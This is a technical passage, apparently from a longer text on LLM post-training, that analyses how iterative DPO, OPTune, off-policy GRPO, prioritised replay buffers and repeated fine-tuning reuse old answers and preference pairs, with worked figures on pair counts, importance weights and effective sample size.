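*RLHF Workflow* (Dong et al., 2024) combines new prompts with heavy reuse of pairs. Each of its three rounds adds pairs from 20,000 new prompts to the pool, then runs DPO over the whole pool twice, with the original fine-tuned model as the reference.

The table counts how often the model sees each pair, assuming that an update follows every collection. The batch size was 128 pairs.

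| After collecting | Pairs in the pool | Updates | Round 1 pairs seen | Round 2 pairs seen | Round 3 pairs seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 20,000 | 313 | 2 times | | |
| Round 2 | 40,000 | 625 | 4 times | 2 times | |
| Round 3 | 60,000 | 938 | 6 times | 4 times | 2 times |

Each round used new prompts, but the model trained on each first-round pair six times. In total it processed 240,000 pairs, of which only 60,000 were distinct. The published pseudocode, read literally, trains before each collection but not after the last one, which would give counts of four, two and zero for pairs from the three rounds. In general, with T rounds and E passes per round over all pairs collected so far, the model sees a pair from round k a total of E(T − k + 1) times, so six rounds of this recipe would show it the first pairs twelve times. The SPPO runs also used fresh prompts but showed the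 model each pair only once, so using fresh prompts doesn't determine how often pairs are repeated.

With a pool, the model also trains on the oldest pairs most often. In the last update, a third of the pairs come from the current model, a third from the model before it, and a third from the original fine-tuned model. Many of the oldest pairs train the model to avoid answers it has almost stopped giving.

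Keeping the reference fixed limits the harm from reusing answers and preference pairs. Once the model has learned to prefer answer A to answer D on the salty-sea prompt, that pair's weight in the gradient has fallen to about 0.05, and with a fixed reference it is still that low when the pair returns in the next round. If the developer replaced the reference with the current policy, the weight would go back to 0.5. A developer who pools old pairs and moves the reference therefore applies the same labels, including the wrong ones, at full strength in every round.

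Old pairs can also be useful because they keep training the model against mistakes it might otherwise return to. Without older data, a model can lose skills, as Llama 2 did with rhyming.

Dong and colleagues trained a good model with this much repetition. Besides the gain on AlpacaEval 2, their iterative model beat single-round DPO on Arena-Hard (29.1% to 22.4%) and MT-Bench (8.46 to 8.17). The two were close on academic tests. The iterative model scored higher on GSM8K (80.7% to 79.8%) and lower on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (60.4% to 61.8%). But the single-round model learned from a fixed dataset and the iterative one from its own recent answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping old pairs.

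In the same project, replacing the reward model with UltraRM while keeping the recipe lowered the length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 31.3% to 20.7%, below the 22.5% for single-round DPO. The choice of reward model therefore mattered more than the choice between one round and three. The researchers also report that other starting checkpoints and more passes could raise the score to 44.8%, but that performance on the academic tests then dropped significantly. They chose the model that scored 31.3% after having people read its answers to random prompts.

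### Regenerating only the low-scoring answers

Keeping old pairs saves a lot of computing. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) timed iterative DPO with a 7-billion-parameter model and found that sampling the answers took 71.8% of the time, training 28.1% and scoring 0.1%. Their method, OPTune, uses the same 48,000 prompts in every round but generates new answers only for the prompts whose previous answers scored worst. For the other prompts, it trains on the old pairs.

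The first of three rounds generated answers to every prompt, and the later two regenerated 30%, 50% or 70% of them. Compared with regenerating every answer, regenerating half should make a round 1.56 times as fast, and regenerating 70% should make it 1.27 times as fast. The researchers report these same speed-ups.

The argument for choosing low-scoring prompts is based on a measurement from the second round. Prompts in the bottom half of the first round's scores accounted for 68.6% of the improvement in reward. Part of the difference between the halves would appear even if the model had learned nothing, since some prompts scored badly because the model happened to write a poor answer, and a second attempt will usually be better.

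On AlpacaEval 2, the model's final length-controlled win rate was 15.4% when it regenerated all of its answers, 15.6% when it regenerated the worst half, 16.5% when it regenerated the worst 70% and 15.3% when it regenerated a random half. The sampling error is about 1.3 points, so none of the differences is convincing. In a small human study, raters preferred OPTune's answers to those from random selection 24% of the time, and preferred those from random selection 15% of the time. They rated OPTune and full regeneration about equally. An early test by Chen and colleagues found that reusing a random half of the answers significantly hurt instruction following, but the AlpacaEval results don't show much harm.

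OPTune could be riskier over more rounds. It keeps the pairs whose answers the reward model scored highly, and these are more likely to include answers the reward model overrates. The policy from each round also becomes the reference for the next, so a reused pair returns at full weight each time. An overrated answer that stays near the top of the ranking would keep winning the same comparison in every round without the model having to generate it again.

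### What a stale answer is worth

A developer who trains on stale answers can correct for their age by weighting them. If an earlier version of the model, π_old, wrote answer y and the current model is π_θ, the importance weight is

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

An answer counts three times if the current model gives it three times as often as the old model did. Suppose the original salty-sea model wrote 100 answers and the model has since reached its optimum for β = 1.

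| Answer | Score | Stored answers | Current probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 10 | 31% | 3.09 |
| B | 1.0 | 40 | 45% | 1.14 |
| C | 0.5 | 30 | 21% | 0.69 |
| D | −1.0 | 20 | 3% | 0.15 |

The plain average score of the stored answers is 0.55, which reflects the old model. The weighted average gives the current model's true average, 1.14, without sampling any new answers.

The correction costs precision, because a few answers now carry most of the weight. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of new answers that would give an equally precise estimate:

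$$\text{ESS} = \frac{n}{1+\mathrm{Var}(w)}$$

Here n is the number of stored answers and the variance is over the old model's answers. In the table, the 100 stored answers are worth about 62 new ones. If the model had moved only to its optimum for β = 5, they would be worth 97. At β = 0.1, where the model gives answer A almost every time, they would be worth 10, because only the ten stored copies of A still matter.

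Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, connect this to the KL divergence. The average of w² over the old model's answers equals the average of w over the current model's, and that is at least exp(KL), because the average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average. Therefore

$$\text{ESS} \le n\,e^{-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

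When the current model's KL divergence from the model that wrote the stored answers is 6 nats, a thousand of those answers are worth at most 2.5 new ones. Preference training often moves a model much further than that.

The bound can also be far too optimistic. If the example also includes the 2,000-word essay E, with its starting probability of one in a thousand and its inflated score, the current model writes E 24% of the time at β = 0.5, so the essay has a weight of about 244. The KL divergence is 1.78 nats, so the bound allows an effective sample size of up to 17 out of 100, but the true figure is 1.6. The essay would be missing from 90% of batches of 100 stored answers, and no weighting of those batches could show that the model now writes it a quarter of the time.

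Long answers make the weights even less stable, because the weight of an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If every token in a 500-token answer is 1% more likely than before, the answer's weight is 145. If every token is 1% less likely, the weight is 0.007. Algorithms such as PPO and GRPO therefore use the ratio for each token separately, and they clip it. For a token with ratio ρ, the objective is

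$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big)$$

A is the advantage, or how much better the whole answer did than others to the same prompt. In GRPO it is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If three out of eight solutions are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one has −0.77. Once training has made a token from a correct solution more than 20% more likely, the clipped term is smaller and the token has no further effect. The same happens when a token from a wrong solution has become more than 20% less likely. Clipping keeps the updates small, but it discards more of the data as the answers get older.

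### How stale the answers can be

GRPO typically makes about four updates on a batch of answers before sampling a new batch. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) raised this to 1,024, so a run of 4,096 updates needed only four large batches. The model still trained on each answer only once, but by the end of each batch, the answers came from a version of the model about a thousand updates old. The experiment therefore tests the effect of using old answers, not of repeatedly training on the same ones.

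They trained five models on maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under standard GRPO, the longer interval reduced accuracy by 4 to 9 points. When they widened the clipping range to between 0 and 5, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned quickly at first, which showed that the stale answers were still informative. Its accuracy then collapsed partway through training.

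The researchers traced the collapse to certain updates on wrong answers. Suppose a stored solution begins with a mistaken substitution, and training has cut the probability of that step to less than a ten-thousandth of its old value. The current model will hardly ever write the lines that follow. But given the mistaken step, the later tokens are about as likely as before, so their ratios are near 1 and GRPO pushes them down at full strength. Many of them may be ordinary algebra that the model needs in its correct solutions. A weight for the whole answer would have almost cancelled these updates because it includes the tiny ratio of the first step, which the token-by-token weights on the later tokens leave out.

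They tested this explanation by removing different tokens from the wrong answers. Removing only the tokens whose own ratio had fallen below 0.0001 did not prevent the collapse, but removing the tokens that came after them did. Their method, μ-GRPO, combines the wide clipping range with a rule that drops a wrong answer entirely if the ratio of any of its tokens falls below the threshold. On average, this removed between 0.2% and 4% of the tokens, depending on the model.

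| Model | GRPO, new answers every 4 updates | GRPO, every 1,024 | μ-GRPO, every 1,024 | Hours, GRPO every 4 | Hours, μ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 22.6% | 18.3% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 29.5% | 25.5% | 29.7% | 20.5 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 48.0% | 23.7 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 50.3% | 41.2% | 48.2% | 58.2 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek, 7B | 66.1% | 60.2% | 68.6% | 61.9 | 51.3 |

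μ-GRPO matched or beat standard GRPO on four models, though three of the differences are under a point, and it fell 2 points short on Qwen3 8B. The accuracy figures come from the best checkpoint in each run, which the researchers chose using the same benchmarks. This hides any decline late in training.

They also varied how often the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote new answers while keeping the number of updates at 4,096. A few batches of new answers were enough for this task. Average accuracy was 47.3% with eight batches, 48.0% with four, 46.1% with two and 45.7% with one. With one batch, the starting model wrote all the answers, and accuracy was still within 2.3 points of the best result.

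The result is encouraging for iterative DPO, which has a similar schedule of a few large batches with many updates on each. DPO also has a partial safeguard against the failure that Tian and colleagues found, because a pair's weight depends on the probabilities of its whole answers. If a rejected answer becomes 10,000 times less likely and the preferred one doesn't change, the implicit reward gap is 9.2β. With β = 1, the pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.0001, and training on it practically stops. With the more usual β = 0.1, the weight falls only to 0.28, so DPO keeps lowering the probability of an answer that the model no longer gives. These experiments also used an exact reward. A reward model could make errors in scoring stale answers, and neither clipping nor the extra rule would correct them.

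### Replay buffers

A replay buffer is a store of past answers that a developer can train on more than once. Replay is standard in other kinds of reinforcement learning, such as game playing. It appeals to developers of language-model agents because a single attempt at a task can be expensive. Ma and colleagues give the example of a search agent that makes eight attempts at each of 128 questions, with up to five searches per attempt, so one batch can take over 5,000 searches. Common algorithms use that batch for one update and then discard it.

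Prioritised replay draws the most informative examples more often, such as those with unusually high or low rewards. With language models, this made training worse than using no replay. An example keeps the same priority while the model changes, so old examples with high priorities are still drawn in place of newer ones long after they have stopped being useful.

FreshPER addresses this by multiplying each priority by exp(−Δ/τ), where Δ is the number of updates since the model wrote the answer and τ controls how quickly the priority decays. With τ = 100, an answer loses half its priority every 69 updates. After 300 updates, its priority is about a twentieth of the original, so it ranks below a new answer whose priority is a tenth of that original. The formula follows from the bound on effective sample size, assuming the KL divergence grows steadily with each update. The effective sample size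 can be much smaller than the bound, so τ has to be chosen by experiment.

In each cycle, FreshPER makes one update on new answers and then several on replayed ones. The researchers tested it on eight tasks with models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They report that, compared with training without replay, it improved results by 46% on a question-answering task with search, 133% on a visual navigation game and 367% on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. These gains are relative, so they look large when the baseline is low. A 367% gain could take a success rate from 2% to 9% or from 10% to 47%.

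The same reasoning could apply to a pool of preference pairs. Dong and colleagues' recipe trains on its oldest pairs three times as often as its newest, the opposite of FreshPER's weighting. These experiments don't show whether gradually giving old pairs less weight would improve DPO, where a fixed reference model already reduces the effect of pairs that the model has learned.

### Repeating problems at a constant budget

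The effect of repetition is hard to measure because extra passes usually mean extra training. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) kept the amount of training constant by repeating smaller sets of problems more often. They trained Qwen2.5 models on maths problems with GRPO. If the total were 50,000 problems, counting repeats, 25 repeats would mean 2,000 distinct problems and 100 repeats would mean 500. Every pass went from easier problems to harder ones, as in their other experiments.

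Performance on held-out problems did not drop significantly with up to 25 repeats, but the model clearly overfitted at 100. The total amount of training mattered much more than the variety of problems until the repetition became extreme.

This limit is higher than the ten replays that hurt LoRR, but the two experiments repeated different things. GRPO samples new answers on every pass, so the model saw the same problems up to 25 times without seeing the same solutions. The reward was an exact check of the final answer, so there were no labelling errors to memorise. Developers who train repeatedly on stored pairs with a reward model's labels have neither advantage. Even with new answers, 25 passes aren't safe for every model. The model Kenton and colleagues trained did worse with only about five times as much repetition.

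### When repetition beat more data

The strongest evidence for repetition comes from supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce example answers. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained three models on long worked solutions written by other models. Every run in their main comparison had 51,200 updates with one example per update, and the runs ranged from 51,200 different examples used once each to 400 examples used 128 times each.

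The table shows average accuracy on two sets of competition maths problems and a set of graduate-level science questions. The last column shows the share of words and word fragments in the training solutions that Olmo3 7B predicted correctly.

| Passes | Distinct examples | Olmo3 7B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B | Olmo3's accuracy on training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% | 76% |
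| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% | 92% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% | 98% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% | 100% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% | 100% |

Repetition more than doubled the accuracy of all three models. The comparison may have understated the benefit, because the researchers had chosen the learning rate that worked best for a single pass over the largest dataset. But the smallest model's accuracy peaked at eight passes and had fallen by more than half by 128 passes.

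Much of the gain came from Olmo3 learning to finish its answers within the 30,000-token limit, which it did 24% of the time after one pass and 89% of the time after 32. Training on incorrect solutions worked about as well as training on correct ones. In a shorter, 16-pass experiment, the model scored 40.0% on one of the maths sets after training on solutions with wrong final answers and 37.3% after training on solutions with right ones. This suggests that the model was learning how to reason at length and reach a conclusion, and 400 examples may be enough to teach that.

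This result doesn't justify making 128 passes over preference pairs. The label on a pair is what the model is supposed to learn, so memorising a wrong label does harm in a way that copying a wrong solution apparently didn't. Supervised training also changes the model little once it reproduces its examples, because the loss is then close to zero, whereas DPO can always lower its loss by widening the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected answers.

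This result undermines a common way of detecting overfitting. Textbooks advise stopping training when validation loss (the loss on held-out examples) starts to rise, but here it kept rising while the benchmark scores rose and levelled off. A developer who followed that advice would have missed most of the improvement. Loss can rise while scores improve because it heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose a model's first choice for the next word is right 75% of the time, and it gives the correct word a probability of 0.6 when it is right and 0.1 when it is wrong. Its average loss is 0.96. After more training, it is right 80% of the time, and the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.001. Its first choice is right more often, but its average loss has risen to 1.39. A held-out solution is also only one of many good ways to answer, so a model can become worse at predicting its exact wording while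 becoming better at solving the problem.

Kopiczko and colleagues suggest instead stopping when accuracy on the training text approaches 100%. This fits Olmo3 and the larger Qwen model, but the smaller Qwen model was already declining as its accuracy rose from 96% to 99.9%. The rule works even less well for DPO, which in the *Antislop* experiments began to damage the model long before it could have memorised all its training pairs. Validation loss was also a poor guide to quality in the DPO experiments described earlier, so a developer who reuses pairs needs to sample answers to new prompts at several points in each round and have a judge other than the training labeller assess them.
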